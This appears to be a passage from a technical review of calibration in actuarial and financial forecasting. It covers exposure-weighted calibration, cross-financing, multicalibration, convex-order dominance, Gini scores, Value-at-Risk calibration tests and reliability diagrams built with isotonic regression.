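If each policy has the same weight, the average cost per year is (0.8 + 1.2)/2 = 1, which equals the premium. But the insurer collects 1.5 and pays out 1.4. Weighting each policy by its exposure gives an average cost per year of 1.4/1.5, or about 0.93, which shows the overcharge. This is equivalent to drawing a random day of cover instead of a random policy.

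The difference between the two averages has a simple formula:

exposure-weighted average − policy-weighted average = Cov(V, Y | X) / E[V | X].

In the example, the covariance is −0.05 and the average exposure is 0.75, so the difference is about −0.07. Policies with short exposures often have high costs per year because some customers cancel after an accident. A driver who wrecks a car after one month, claims 6,000 and cancels has an exposure of 1/12 and a cost of 72,000 per year. A policy-weighted average gives this driver the same weight as someone with a full year of cover.

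Wüthrich compares four definitions, which the table gives in the notation used here.

| Type of calibration | Condition |
|---|---|
| Policy-weighted | E[Y \| X] = X |
| Exposure-weighted | E[VY \| X] = E[VX \| X] |
| By total premium | E[VY \| VX] = VX |
| At each exposure | E[Y \| X, V] = X |

Calibration at each exposure implies the other three conditions, by the tower property. No other implication holds in general. The example above satisfies only the policy-weighted condition.

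Calibration by total premium can also hide cross-financing. Suppose half the policies run for a year at an annual premium of 1 and half run for six months at an annual premium of 2, so the total premium for each policy is 1. If the full-year policies cost 1.2 each and the half-year policies 0.8, the average cost is also 1, and the premiums are calibrated by total premium. But policies with an annual premium of 1 cost 1.2 per year, and those with an annual premium of 2 cost 1.6, so customers with the higher annual premium subsidise the others.

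All four definitions coincide if every policy has the same exposure. If exposures vary, the policy-weighted, exposure-weighted and at-each-exposure conditions coincide as long as

E[Y | X, V] = E[Y | X],

which means that among policies with the same annual premium, the expected cost per year does not depend on the length of cover. The policy-weighted and exposure-weighted averages already agree if V and Y are uncorrelated at each premium.

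Many actuarial models assume that costs per year do not depend on exposure in this way, but Wüthrich advises insurers to doubt this assumption. High-risk customers may choose shorter contracts, some dangers are seasonal (avalanches happen mostly in winter), and accidents lead to cancellations. Because customers can cancel, the insurer learns the exposure only when the contract ends, so it can't set the premium by exposure. Wüthrich therefore recommends the exposure-weighted condition, which requires each annual premium to bring in enough to pay for its claims.

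The artificial portfolio described earlier, with premiums between 800 and 1,200, shows how much the choice can matter. It satisfies the policy-weighted condition exactly. Policies with premiums up to 1,000 have exposures between 0.5 and 1, and among policies with the same premium, the longer ones cost more per year. Above 1,000, exposures lie between 1 and 1.5, and the longer policies cost less per year. These patterns produce the shortfall of about 42 at low premiums and the surplus of 25 at high ones, so customers with high premiums subsidise those with low premiums.

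Most theoretical papers avoid the problem by assuming that every policy has the same exposure. Applied actuaries usually check the exposure-weighted version without saying so, because they compare exposure-weighted averages of premiums and costs.

### Subsidies within a price cohort

Auto-calibration rules out transfers between cohorts but still allows them within a cohort. In the example with full-year and half-year policies, the insurer could lower the annual premium from 1 to about 0.93, which would make the cohort self-financing. Full-year customers would still pay 0.93 for an annual cost of 0.8, and half-year customers would pay the same rate for an annual cost of 1.2.

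Premiums of 2, 8 and 8 for types A, B and C also transfer money between types. Type B pays 8 for an expected cost of 6, and type C pays 8 for an expected cost of 10. Averaged over all policies, this moves 0.5 per policy from B to C, the same amount that the premiums of 3, 6 and 8 moved from A to C.

| Premiums for A, B and C | Auto-calibrated | Transfer per average policy | Who overpays |
|---|---|---|---|
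| 3, 6, 8 | No | 0.5 | A |
| 2, 8, 8 | Yes | 0.5 | B |
| 5, 5, 5 | Yes | 1.5 | A |
| 2, 6, 10 | Yes | 0 | Nobody |

A flat premium of 5 transfers three times as much money between policyholders as the miscalibrated price list. It still counts as free of cross-financing because all policyholders pay the same price and so form a single cohort. Describing auto-calibration as "no cross-financing" is therefore misleading unless one adds "between price cohorts".

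Whether a subsidy within a cohort is a fault depends on what the insurer knows. If it has no data that separate B from C, it can't charge them different premiums, and 8 is the best price for both. Charpentier and colleagues regard averaging among policyholders with similar premiums as an application of mutuality, the principle that members of a group share their risks. But a rival that can separate the two types could offer B a premium of 7. The first insurer would then be left with type C customers, who each pay 8 and cost 10. The earlier argument about customers who leave doesn't apply here, because leaving now depends on type as well as premium.

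Some subsidies within a cohort are compulsory. Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the European Union have had to charge men and women with otherwise identical rating factors the same premium. Suppose there are equally many male and female drivers, alike in other respects, and that men cost 550 each and women 450. A common premium of 500 is self-financing, and each woman pays 50 towards men's claims. Insurers may still calculate the separate costs internally. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) calls this internal estimate the technical premium and the price charged the commercial premium. The difference between them shows the insurer which policyholders subsidise others and which are subsidised.

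### Multicalibration

A stronger condition also rules out transfers between chosen groups within a cohort:

E[Y | X, group] = X.

Multicalibration, a machine learning concept from 2018, requires that the average cost among customers in the same group with the same premium equal that premium. Averaging over premium levels shows that each group's average premium also equals its average cost.

Whether a premium is multicalibrated depends on which groups the insurer chooses. Suppose it separates type A from types B and C. Premiums of 2, 8 and 8 are then multicalibrated, and the flat premium of 5 is not, because type A pays 5 and costs 2. With premiums of 2, 8 and 8, B subsidizes C, but the insurer would detect this only by putting them in different groups. The true means 2, 6 and 10 are multicalibrated for every grouping by type. In general, a strongly calibrated premium is multicalibrated with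 respect to any groups defined by the features.

Denuit and colleagues derive the condition from an idea of fairness. They call a premium fair with respect to a sensitive feature, such as disability, if customers who pay the same premium have the same expected claims whatever their value of that feature. A fair premium can still be wrong. For example, if every group paying 500 has expected claims of 480, the premium is too high. A premium is multicalibrated exactly when it is both fair in this sense and auto-calibrated.

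Unlike many fairness rules, this one should make forecasts more accurate. Replacing X by E[Y | X] never raises the expected Bregman loss, and neither does then replacing E[Y | X] by E[Y | X, group], because the latter uses more information. But an insurer has to estimate these averages, and the estimates contain errors.

### A test on French motor policies

Denuit and colleagues tested the approach on 677,991 French motor liability policies, using 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The outcome was the number of claims per year. Their baseline was a Poisson model with smooth curves for the numerical features, and they grouped policies by vehicle age: up to three years, over three and up to nine, and over nine.

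They corrected the premiums in rounds. In each round, they sorted policies into ten bands by current premium, split each band by vehicle age and calculated the average error in each of the 30 cells. A cell with few policies gives an unreliable average, so they mixed it with the average error of the whole premium band. The cell's own average had the weight w/(w + c), where w is the cell's exposure and c is a constant chosen by the analyst. They then added a fifth of this weighted average to the premiums and started the next round. With a very large c, the cells' own averages have almost no weight, and the procedure corrects only for auto-calibration.

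They compared this with a one-step method, which directly estimates the average number of claims at each premium, either for all policies together or separately within each age band. A second experiment used the exact vehicle age instead of the three bands and replaced the premium bands with smooth curves. The table shows the Poisson deviance on the test data (lower is better) and the Gini score, which measures how well the premiums rank policies by risk (higher is better).

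| Premiums | Deviance (age bands) | Gini (age bands) | Deviance (exact age) | Gini (exact age) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36,311 | 0.578 | 36,311 | 0.578 |
| Auto-calibrated, in rounds | 33,883 | 0.724 | 33,793 | 0.694 |
| Auto-calibrated, one step | 33,912 | 0.722 | 33,799 | 0.697 |
| Multicalibrated, in rounds | 33,780 | 0.688 | 33,782 | 0.690 |
| Multicalibrated, one step | 33,809 | 0.694 | 33,815 | 0.702 |

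The baseline premiums were clearly too low in the highest bands. Auto-calibration removed this error and reduced the deviance by 6.7%. Among policies with the same premium, differences between vehicle ages remained, but multicalibration largely removed them too.

The additional gain in accuracy was small. With age bands, multicalibration in rounds lowered the deviance by a further 0.3%, or 103 points. Switching from premium bands to smooth curves lowered the deviance of the auto-calibrated premiums by 90 points without using vehicle age, so the choice of smoothing method mattered almost as much. With exact ages, multicalibration in rounds gained only 11 points, and the one-step method did slightly worse with vehicle age than without it. Adding vehicle age can't reduce accuracy when the true averages are used, so estimation error must have outweighed the benefit.

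It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from calibration. The paper lists vehicle age among the baseline's rating factors in the first experiment, but in the second, which uses the same baseline, it describes vehicle age as a variable used only for calibration. If the baseline did not use vehicle age, multicalibration partly just added a missing feature.

The Gini scores are harder to interpret. With age bands, isotonic regression produces the one-step auto-calibrated premiums. It can give neighbouring policies the same premium but never reverses their order, so better ranking can't explain the rise in Gini score from 0.578 to 0.722. The way the score handles ties or exposures may have contributed. Among the corrected premiums with age bands, the multicalibrated ones had the lowest deviance but lower Gini scores than the auto-calibrated ones, so an insurer that selected models by Gini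 score would have rejected them.

### Conflicts with other aims

Multicalibration conflicts with demographic parity, a fairness rule under which premiums must have the same distribution in every group. Parity makes the average premium equal across groups, while multicalibration makes it equal to each group's average cost, so both can hold only if all groups have the same average cost. If disabled drivers cost 500 on average and other drivers 400, multicalibrated premiums also average 500 and 400. People who think that disabled drivers should not pay more for their higher risk will not accept this as fair, and the disagreement can't be settled mathematically.

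A ban on a rating factor can make multicalibration impossible. In the example with a common premium of 500, men cost 550 and women 450. To multicalibrate by gender, the insurer would have to charge them different amounts, which the law forbids. Multicalibration by a banned feature is possible only if customers who pay the same premium have the same expected cost whatever their value of that feature.

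Denuit and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to features that insurers may use. EU guidelines allow a factor that is correlated with gender, as the power of the car may be, only if it affects claims in its own right. Denuit and colleagues suggest, for example, that an insurer could multicalibrate by such a factor to show that it uses the factor responsibly. Drivers of powerful cars would then pay for their own claims, but men and women with the same premium could still have different costs.

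Small groups are a practical obstacle. Mixing averages stabilises their premiums but also slows their correction. Denuit and colleagues stop when the next round would change no cell's average premium by more than 1%. Each round applies a fifth of the correction, so a cell whose own average has full weight may still be wrong by 5% when the rounds stop. If c is 100 years of exposure and a cell has only 25, the cell's own average error has a weight of 25/125 = 0.2. The cell may then still be wrong by 25% if the premium band as a whole is correct.

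More groups make the cells smaller. Ten premium bands and three vehicle ages give 30 cells, and splitting these by the 22 French regions in the data would give 660. With roughly 407,000 training policies, the average cell would then contain about 600, and cells in the smallest regions would contain far fewer.

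## Comparing forecasts that are auto-calibrated

Two price lists can both be auto-calibrated and still differ in quality. Suppose that in Gatti's example one model separates type A policies from the rest but groups B and C together, while another separates type C but groups A and B together. Their premiums for types A, B and C are (2, 8, 8) and (3⅓, 3⅓, 10). Under both lists, each price cohort's premiums equal its expected claims, so calibration doesn't favour either list.

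We can next compare the forecasts' average losses. Each policy again costs either nothing or twice the mean cost for its type, with equal probability.

| Loss for forecast x and outcome y | (2, 8, 8) | (3⅓, 3⅓, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| (y − x)² | 38.0 | 38.7 |
| (y − x)²(y + 2x) | 972 | 954 |

Both losses are consistent for the mean. The cubic loss is the Bregman loss for φ(u) = u³, which is convex for positive amounts. It penalises errors more heavily on expensive policies. The list that recognises type A has the lower squared error, but the list that recognises type C has the lower cubic loss.

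Krüger and Ziegel cite the economist Andrew Patton for three causes of such disagreements: differences in forecasters' information, misspecified models, and errors in estimating model parameters. The two price lists contain no estimation errors, so differences in information alone can produce a disagreement.

### Dominance and elementary scores

Forecast A dominates forecast B if A's expected loss is no higher than B's under every consistent loss. There are infinitely many consistent losses, but each is a mixture of simple ones.

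Take a threshold θ and the convex function φ(u) = max(u − θ, 0), which is flat up to θ and then rises with slope 1. Its Bregman loss is the elementary score

L_θ(x, y) = |y − θ| if θ lies between x and y, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a reinsurer offers to take over the claims of any policy for a price θ. An insurer that trusts its forecasts accepts the offer for every policy whose forecast is above θ. It regrets the decision if the forecast and the outcome y fall on opposite sides of θ, and the regret is |y − θ|. Schervish's cost thresholds work the same way for yes/no outcomes.

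Every Bregman loss adds up these regrets over all thresholds, with the second derivative of φ as the weight:

L(x, y) = ∫ L_θ(x, y) φ''(θ) dθ.

A constant weight of 2 gives squared error. For example, with a forecast of 2 and an outcome of 4, the integral of 2(4 − θ) from 2 to 4 is (4 − 2)² = 4. The weight 2/θ gives the Poisson deviance, and 6θ gives the cubic loss in the table above.

A therefore dominates B exactly when A's expected elementary score is no higher than B's at every threshold θ. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) states this result and recommends plotting the expected score against θ, which it calls a Murphy diagram. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, the choice of loss can't reverse their ranking.

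The price lists are easier to compare by their average gain from reinsurance, E[(Y − θ) · 1{X > θ}]. A higher gain means a lower elementary score.

| Reinsurance price θ | (5, 5, 5) | (2, 8, 8) | (3⅓, 3⅓, 10) | (2, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

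Neither (2, 8, 8) nor (3⅓, 3⅓, 10) dominates the other. The first is better for prices between 2 and 6 because it separates the cheap policies from the rest, and the second is better between 6 and 10 because it separates the expensive ones. The true means (2, 6, 10) do at least as well as every other list at every price, and the flat premium never does better than any other list.

### The convex order

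For auto-calibrated forecasts, we can tell which one dominates without looking at the outcomes. The expected Bregman loss of any forecast is

E[L(X, Y)] = E[φ(Y)] − E[φ(X)] − E[φ'(X)(Y − X)].

Under auto-calibration, the errors Y − X cancel on average whatever weight we give to each forecast value. The function φ' is one such weight, so the last term is zero and

E[L(X, Y)] = E[φ(Y)] − E[φ(X)],

provided that these expectations are finite. The term E[φ(Y)] is the same for all forecasts of the same outcome. The better forecast under this loss is therefore the one with the higher E[φ(X)].

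A random variable X is larger than Y in convex order if E[φ(X)] ≥ E[φ(Y)] for every convex function φ. Krüger and Ziegel's central result is that one auto-calibrated forecast dominates another if and only if it is larger in convex order.

Their own proof uses elementary scores, which only require finite means. It also covers forecasts that are not auto-calibrated, for which the gain at threshold θ is

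E[(Y − θ) · 1{X > θ}] = E[max(X − θ, 0)] + E[(m(X) − X) · 1{X > θ}].

The first term on the right depends only on the distribution of the forecasts. The second measures miscalibration above the threshold and is zero when the forecasts are auto-calibrated.

Since u and −u are both convex functions of u, two variables that the convex order ranks must have the same mean. The larger one has at least as high a variance, because u² is convex too. With squared error the formula for the expected loss becomes

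E[(Y − X)²] = Var(Y) − Var(X).

The costs in Gatti's example have a variance of 47 and the premiums (2, 8, 8) have a variance of 9. The difference is the 38 in the first table. The premiums (3⅓, 3⅓, 10) have a lower variance, 8.3, but (2, 8, 8) does not dominate them. So a higher variance is not enough for dominance in general, although it is enough if both forecasts are normally distributed with the same mean.

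The strongly calibrated forecast M = E[Y | Z] is the largest in convex order among the auto-calibrated forecasts computed from Z. If X is another such forecast, the tower property gives X = E[M | X], and Jensen's inequality then gives E[φ(X)] ≤ E[φ(M)] for every convex function φ. Wüthrich proves that the order is strict unless X equals M almost surely.

### Forecasters with different information

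An example from Krüger and Ziegel shows that the better forecaster need not know everything the other knows. Let

Y = Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃ + Z₄,

where the four terms are independent, have the same distribution and have mean zero. Forecaster A sees Z₁ and Z₂ and forecasts their sum. Forecaster B sees only Z₃ and forecasts that. Both are auto-calibrated, because the terms that a forecaster can't see average zero whatever the forecast.

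Convex order depends only on the forecasts' distributions. B's forecast has the same distribution as Z₁. A's forecast is Z₁ plus a term whose mean is zero whatever the value of Z₁, and by Jensen's inequality, adding such a term never lowers the expectation of a convex function. A's forecast therefore dominates B's, even though A can't work out Z₃. Earlier work had shown this for normally distributed terms, but the argument holds for any common distribution with mean zero.

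Suppose each term is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The mean squared error is then 2 for A and 3 for B, and adding the two forecasts would reduce it to 1. The number of terms a forecaster sees does not determine which forecast dominates. If Z₃ were instead 2 or −2, B would forecast 2 or −2 every time, while A would forecast 0 half the time, and B would dominate A.

If one forecaster knows everything the other knows, and both forecast the conditional mean, the better-informed forecast dominates. Hajo Holzmann and Matthias Eulert proved this in 2014. The result applies, for instance, to forecasts of the same value made at different times. Suppose a monthly indicator keeps 80% of last month's deviation from its average and adds an independent shock with variance 1. The mean squared error is 1 for a forecast made one month ahead and 1.64 for one made two months ahead. The two-month forecast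 also varies less, with a variance of 1.14 instead of 1.78.

When the outcome is yes/no and the forecasts take finitely many values, the theorem reduces to DeGroot and Fienberg's result on refinement. Economists use the same order to compare risky investments, but with the opposite preference. Of two investments with the same mean, a risk-averse investor prefers the one that is smaller in convex order, and economists call the extra variation in the other "noise". Krüger and Ziegel avoid that word for forecasts because the extra variation in an auto-calibrated forecast is information.

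They tested the theory on the daily volatility of the Dow Jones share index over 3,580 days from 2004 to 2018. One model used the VIX, an index of volatility derived from option prices, and the other used past absolute returns. The least-squares line of outcomes against forecasts had a slope of 1.010 for the VIX model and 1.003 for the returns model, and a test did not reject auto-calibration for either. Another test rejected the hypothesis that the VIX forecasts were smaller in convex order than the returns forecasts, but did not reject the reverse. By the theorem, the VIX model should then dominate. A direct test was consistent with this, rejecting dominance by the returns model (p below 0.01) but not by the VIX model (p = 1). The weak point is the test of auto-calibration, which only fits a straight line.

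### Spread without calibration

Greater spread indicates a better forecast only when the forecasts are calibrated. Let Y = X_A + ε, where X_A and ε are independent and standard normal. Forecaster A reports X_A, and forecaster B reports X_A plus an independent standard normal error. B's forecasts have a variance of 2, compared with 1 for A's, and are larger in convex order. But B's mean squared error is also higher, at 2 compared with 1.

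When B forecasts x, the average outcome is only x/2. Halving B's forecasts makes them auto-calibrated and reduces their variance to ½. The theorem now applies and ranks the two correctly, with mean squared errors of 1 for A and 1.5 for the corrected B. An overfitted model resembles B because its forecasts vary with noise in its training data.

Krüger and Ziegel compared inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters with a simple rule that repeats the latest known inflation rate, using data from 1984 to 2018. For the current quarter, the rule's forecasts had a standard deviation of 1.16 and a mean squared error of 1.41, against 0.92 and 0.67 for the survey. The least-squares slope of outcomes on forecasts was 0.47 for the rule and 0.90 for the survey, so on average less than half of a movement in the rule's forecast showed up in inflation.

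Auto-calibration is not necessary for dominance, however. If two forecasts equal the same conditional mean plus an error, and these errors are symmetric around zero and contain no information about the outcome, the forecast with the smaller errors dominates. A miscalibrated forecast can even dominate a calibrated one. In the example with four terms, let the terms be standard normal and let A forecast only 80% of Z₁ + Z₂. A now varies too little, so regressing the outcome on A gives a slope of 1.25 instead of 1. A still dominates B, with a mean squared error of 2.08 compared with 3 for B.

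### When the Gini score is safe to use

Actuaries often choose between models by their Gini score. They sort the policies from the highest forecast to the lowest and plot the share of total claims that comes from the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. If the ranking is useless, the curve is the diagonal. The Gini score is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the area they would get by sorting on actual claims.

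Let R be the rank of a policy's forecast, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The area under the curve is

E[Y · R] / E[Y].

This formula depends on the forecasts only through their ranks. Doubling every premium leaves the score unchanged, and so does adding 100 to every premium. The score can't be strictly consistent, because twice the true means would score the same as the true means.

Wüthrich proved that this defect disappears if all the competing forecasts are auto-calibrated. Since R depends only on the forecast, averaging within each price cohort turns E[Y · R] into E[X · R]. The area between the curve and the diagonal then becomes

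E|X − X'| / (4 E[X]),

where X' is the forecast for another policy drawn independently. The outcomes have dropped out, and the score depends only on how far apart two randomly chosen premiums are on average.

The distance |x − c| is a convex function of x for any fixed c, so it has a higher average for a forecast that is larger in convex order. Let M again be the true conditional mean and M' its value for an independently drawn policy. Replacing first X by M and then X' by M' gives

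E|X − X'| ≤ E|M − X'| ≤ E|M − M'|.

Wüthrich shows that at least one of these inequalities is strict unless X equals M. Therefore, among auto-calibrated forecasts that use the same features, the true mean alone has the highest Gini score. The same holds for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common score for yes/no outcomes, because it is a rescaled Gini score.

In Gatti's example, the average distance between two premiums is 3.5 for the true means, 3 for (2, 8, 8), 2.5 for (3⅓, 3⅓, 10) and 0 for the flat premium. The Gini score therefore ranks (2, 8, 8) above (3⅓, 3⅓, 10), although neither dominates the other. As with squared error, the ranking in such cases depends on an implicit choice of weights, and an insurer that cares mostly about expensive policies may prefer (3⅓, 3⅓, 10).

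The proof assumes that forecasts have a continuous distribution, so that no two policies tie. The price lists in the example violate this assumption, but the distance formula still works if tied policies share their average rank. Ties are common in practice because, as Brauer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights*, tree-based models produce them by construction and large portfolios contain many customers with identical features. They found the score surprisingly sensitive to the treatment of ties. With a flat premium, for example, all policies tie and the score should be zero, but a program that happened to list the policies from the most to the least expensive would give the flat premium a perfect score. They therefore adapt the score to ties and to different exposures.

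These complications are relevant to the earlier test with French motor policies, in which multicalibration by age band lowered the Gini score. If the averages were exact, the multicalibrated premiums would use more information, be larger in convex order and score at least as high. The fall must therefore come from estimation error or how the score was computed.

### One parameter for every loss

The choice of loss matters when fitting a model as well as when comparing finished forecasts. Fitting a misspecified model by least squares usually gives different parameters from minimising the Poisson deviance. *T-calibration in semi-parametric models* (Mühlemann and Ziegel, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome is Z² plus independent noise, where Z is a standard normal feature, and the model forecasts bZ. For a positive threshold θ, the elementary score is lowest at b = ±√θ, so the best slope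 is ±1 for a threshold of 1 and ±2 for a threshold of 4.

Mühlemann and Ziegel prove that if a single parameter value is best under all elementary scores, the resulting forecast is auto-calibrated. They assume that the model has a free intercept, so that the analyst can raise or lower all forecasts by any small amount a. The reinsurance example helps to explain the proof:

- Lowering all forecasts by a changes the decision at price θ only for policies with forecasts from θ to θ + a, which the insurer now keeps. Since this can't be an improvement, their average cost is at least θ.
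- Raising all forecasts by a changes the decision at price θ + a for the same policies, which the insurer now hands over. Since this can't be an improvement either, their average cost is at most θ + a.

As a shrinks to zero, the average cost of policies with forecast θ has to equal θ.

The theorem covers only this direction, although the abstract says "if and only if", and the converse is false in general. A linear model with all slopes equal to zero and an intercept of E[Y] forecasts E[Y] for everyone. That forecast is auto-calibrated, but other parameter values usually do better under some or all losses. Agreement between all losses also doesn't prove that the model is correctly specified, because a model that leaves out a relevant feature can still be the best possible one for the features it includes.

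The theorem suggests a way to diagnose misspecification, because if a model has a free intercept and its best forecast is not auto-calibrated, its best parameters must depend on the loss. Mühlemann and Ziegel had hoped to use the range of these parameters to measure how badly a model is misspecified, but they found this difficult even with a single feature.

### Accurate forecasts that fail calibration tests

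Banks have to forecast how much their investments may lose, and regulators check the calibration of these forecasts. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, show that the most accurate forecast can fail such a check while a much worse one passes. They evaluated forecasts for futures on the S&P 500 share index over 3,617 trading days from 2008 to the end of 2021.

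One target was the variance of the next day's return, which is the mean of the squared return if the average return is zero. The other was the 1% Value-at-Risk, the level that the return should fall below on one day in a hundred. This is a quantile, so calibration means that, among days with the same forecast, returns fall below the forecast 1% of the time.

The HAR model uses price movements within each day, while the GARCH model uses only daily returns. Historical simulation takes the 1% quantile of the previous 250 days. The loss for the variance is QLIKE, a Bregman loss with φ(u) = −log u, and the loss for the Value-at-Risk is consistent for quantiles. A p-value below 0.05 counts against calibration.

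| Target | Model | Average loss | p-value of calibration test | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | HAR | 1.775 | 0.001 | 0.034 | 6.732 |
| Variance | GARCH | 2.522 | 0.991 | 0.000 | 5.951 |
| 1% Value-at-Risk | HAR | 4.018 | 0.003 | 0.270 | 1.831 |
| 1% Value-at-Risk | GARCH | 4.089 | 0.006 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
| 1% Value-at-Risk | Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.321 | 0.077 | 0.543 |

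HAR has the lowest loss for both targets, and its loss is statistically significantly lower than every other method's, except GARCH's for Value-at-Risk. But the test rejects HAR's calibration in both cases. It does not reject the calibration of the GARCH variance forecasts or historical simulation, which have the highest losses.

The last two columns show why. Miscalibration is the loss that a straight-line correction of the forecasts would remove, and discrimination is how much the corrected forecasts improve on the best constant forecast. For the variance, HAR loses 0.034 through miscalibration but gains 0.781 over GARCH through better discrimination. The p-value reflects only how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, and with thousands of days of data even a small error can produce a low p-value. Dimitriadis and Puke add that calibration is easier for a forecast that hardly changes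 than for one that varies a lot from day to day.

These results are consistent with the theorem on convex order, which applies only when both forecasts are auto-calibrated. The theorem also helps explain the result for the variance, because HAR's forecasts contain more information and so would have the lower expected loss once corrected.

Dimitriadis and Puke see a potentially serious shortcoming in banking regulation, because tests of calibration alone could lead banks to prefer historical simulation, which reacts slowly to a crisis. At the 1% level, historical simulation passed four of seven standard tests, while HAR, GARCH and two other models passed none. Regulators still have reason to test calibration, because a bank that relied on the uncorrected HAR forecasts would have underestimated its risk. Returns fell below HAR's 1% forecast on 2.3% of days, compared with 1.3% for historical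 simulation. But correcting HAR's forecasts is better than switching to historical simulation, since even uncorrected they have a much lower loss.

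## Plotting and measuring miscalibration

When a test rejects calibration, as it does for the HAR model, it doesn't show which forecasts are too high or too low. To see this, forecasters use a reliability diagram, which plots an estimate of the recalibration curve m(x) against x, where m(x) is the average outcome among cases with forecast x. If the forecast is auto-calibrated, the true curve lies on the diagonal. Where it doesn't, its vertical distance from the diagonal is the average error at that forecast value.

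### Reading a reliability diagram

In Gatti's example, customers of types A, B and C cost 2, 6 and 10 on average. With premiums of 3, 6 and 8, the diagram consists of the points (3, 2), (6, 6) and (8, 10). Type A's point is 1 below the diagonal because these customers overpay, and type C's is 2 above it because they underpay. The curve is steeper than the diagonal because premiums rise by only 5 from type A to type C, while costs rise by 8.

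| Curve | Problem with the forecasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above the diagonal | Too low | Correct probabilities, cubed: a forecast of 12.5% has an event rate of 50% |
| Below the diagonal | Too high | Correct premiums, doubled: a premium of 20 has an average cost of 10 |
| Flatter, crossing the diagonal | Vary too much | Quantile-mapped temperatures: 30°C is followed by 26°C on average, and 10°C by 14°C |
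| Steeper, crossing the diagonal | Vary too little | Premiums of 3, 6 and 8 for costs of 2, 6 and 10 |
| Horizontal | Contain no information about the mean | The average of two die rolls as a forecast of the next roll |
| Falling | Rank cases in the wrong order | Rain forecasts of 80% on dry days and 20% on wet days |

The cubed probabilities are Ziegel's example of a badly calibrated forecast that still ranks cases well. A constant forecast of the overall mean, by contrast, gives a single point on the diagonal. Analysts often add a histogram of the forecasts to show how many cases lie behind each part of the curve.

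### Binning

The classical way to estimate the curve for yes/no outcomes has three steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, often ten.
2. In each interval, divide the number of events by the number of cases.
3. Plot this event rate against the midpoint of the interval, join the points and add the diagonal.

Plotting the event rate against the midpoint of each forecast interval can make calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated. For example, if all forecasts between 0% and 10% are 2%, and the event happens 2% of the time, the point appears at (5%, 2%), below the diagonal. Plotting the event rate against the average forecast in the interval avoids this.

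A more serious problem is the choice of bins. Suppose a forecaster issues four different probabilities, 100 times each.

| Forecast | Events in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 30% | 36 |
| 40% | 34 |

With two bins, one for the two lower forecasts and one for the two higher ones, the event rates match the average forecasts of 15% and 35%, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. With three bins, with only the 20% and 30% forecasts combined, the event rates are 16%, 25% and 34% for average forecasts of 10%, 25% and 40%. The curve is clearly too flat, and the forecaster seems to exaggerate. With four bins, the curve zigzags around the diagonal.

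These diagrams are all correct. Wide bins let errors cancel out, while narrow bins contain few cases and so give noisy averages. With only 100 cases per forecast, even the zigzag may be partly due to chance. Ziegel warns that a diagram can look very different with 9, 10 or 11 bins, which makes it easy for a forecaster to choose the most flattering version.

Smoothing methods replace the fixed bins with a moving window, whose width the analyst has to choose. In the artificial insurance portfolio from earlier sections, Wüthrich used windows containing 10% of the policies. The resulting curves showed roughly the right errors but were wiggly, and in a more complicated case it would be hard to tell whether a wiggle was noise or miscalibration.

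### Lift charts and actual-versus-expected plots

Actuaries use binned diagrams under other names. They sort policies by annual premium and split them into groups with roughly equal total exposure. For each group, they divide total claims by total exposure to get the actual cost per year, and total premiums by total exposure to get the expected cost. An actual-versus-expected plot shows the actual cost against the expected cost, with the diagonal for comparison. A lift chart shows both costs against the group number, from lowest to highest annual premium.

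The two charts contain the same information. The lift chart spaces the groups evenly, which makes it easier to read when most premiums are close together. Its name refers to the rise from the lowest group to the highest. A large rise in premiums is desirable only if costs rise too, so the chart needs both lines.

In the artificial portfolio, Wüthrich could see the pricing errors clearly with 10 groups and, despite more noise, could still make them out with 100. The area between the two lines is an unreliable measure of miscalibration because it depends on the horizontal scale. By this measure, one price list may look better than another in a lift chart but worse in an actual-versus-expected plot.

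To compare two price lists directly, actuaries sort policies by the ratio of the two premiums, divide them into groups, and plot both premiums and the actual cost for each group. This double lift chart highlights the policies on which the price lists disagree most. Separate lift charts can't show this because each sorts the policies differently.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression uses the data to determine the bins. It assumes that the recalibration curve never falls, meaning that the average outcome does not decrease as the forecast increases. It finds the non-decreasing sequence of values closest to the outcomes in squared error.

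The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this sequence. It sorts the cases by forecast and starts with one group for each distinct forecast. Whenever a group has a higher average outcome than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and recomputes the average. It stops when no group has a higher average than the next.

Suppose four cases, sorted from lowest to highest forecast, have outcomes 1, 3, 2 and 6. The only fall is from 3 to 2, so the algorithm merges these two cases and gives each their average, 2.5. The sequence is now 1, 2.5, 2.5, 6, which never falls. One merger can make another necessary. If the first outcome were 2.8 instead of 1, it would be higher than the new average of 2.5, so the algorithm would merge all three cases, giving 2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 6.

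For the four probabilities in the binning example, the algorithm merges 16% with 14% and 36% with 34%, so the fitted curve is 15%, 15%, 35%, 35%. These are the same two groups that made the forecaster look perfect, but the diagram plots the fitted values against the original forecasts instead of each group's average forecast, so the errors of 5 percentage points remain visible.

Timo Dimitriadis, Tilmann Gneiting and Alexander Jordan proposed reliability diagrams of this kind for yes/no outcomes in 2021, and Gneiting and Resin extended them to means, quantiles and other targets. They call the approach CORP:

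- Consistent: with enough data, the estimate approaches the true curve, provided that the true curve never falls.
- Optimally binned: no other non-decreasing sequence has a lower average loss on the same data. This holds for every Bregman loss at once, so the choice of loss doesn't affect the diagram.
- Reproducible: the analyst has no bins or window widths to choose.
- PAV-based: the estimate comes from the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

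With policies of different lengths, the algorithm weights each average by exposure.

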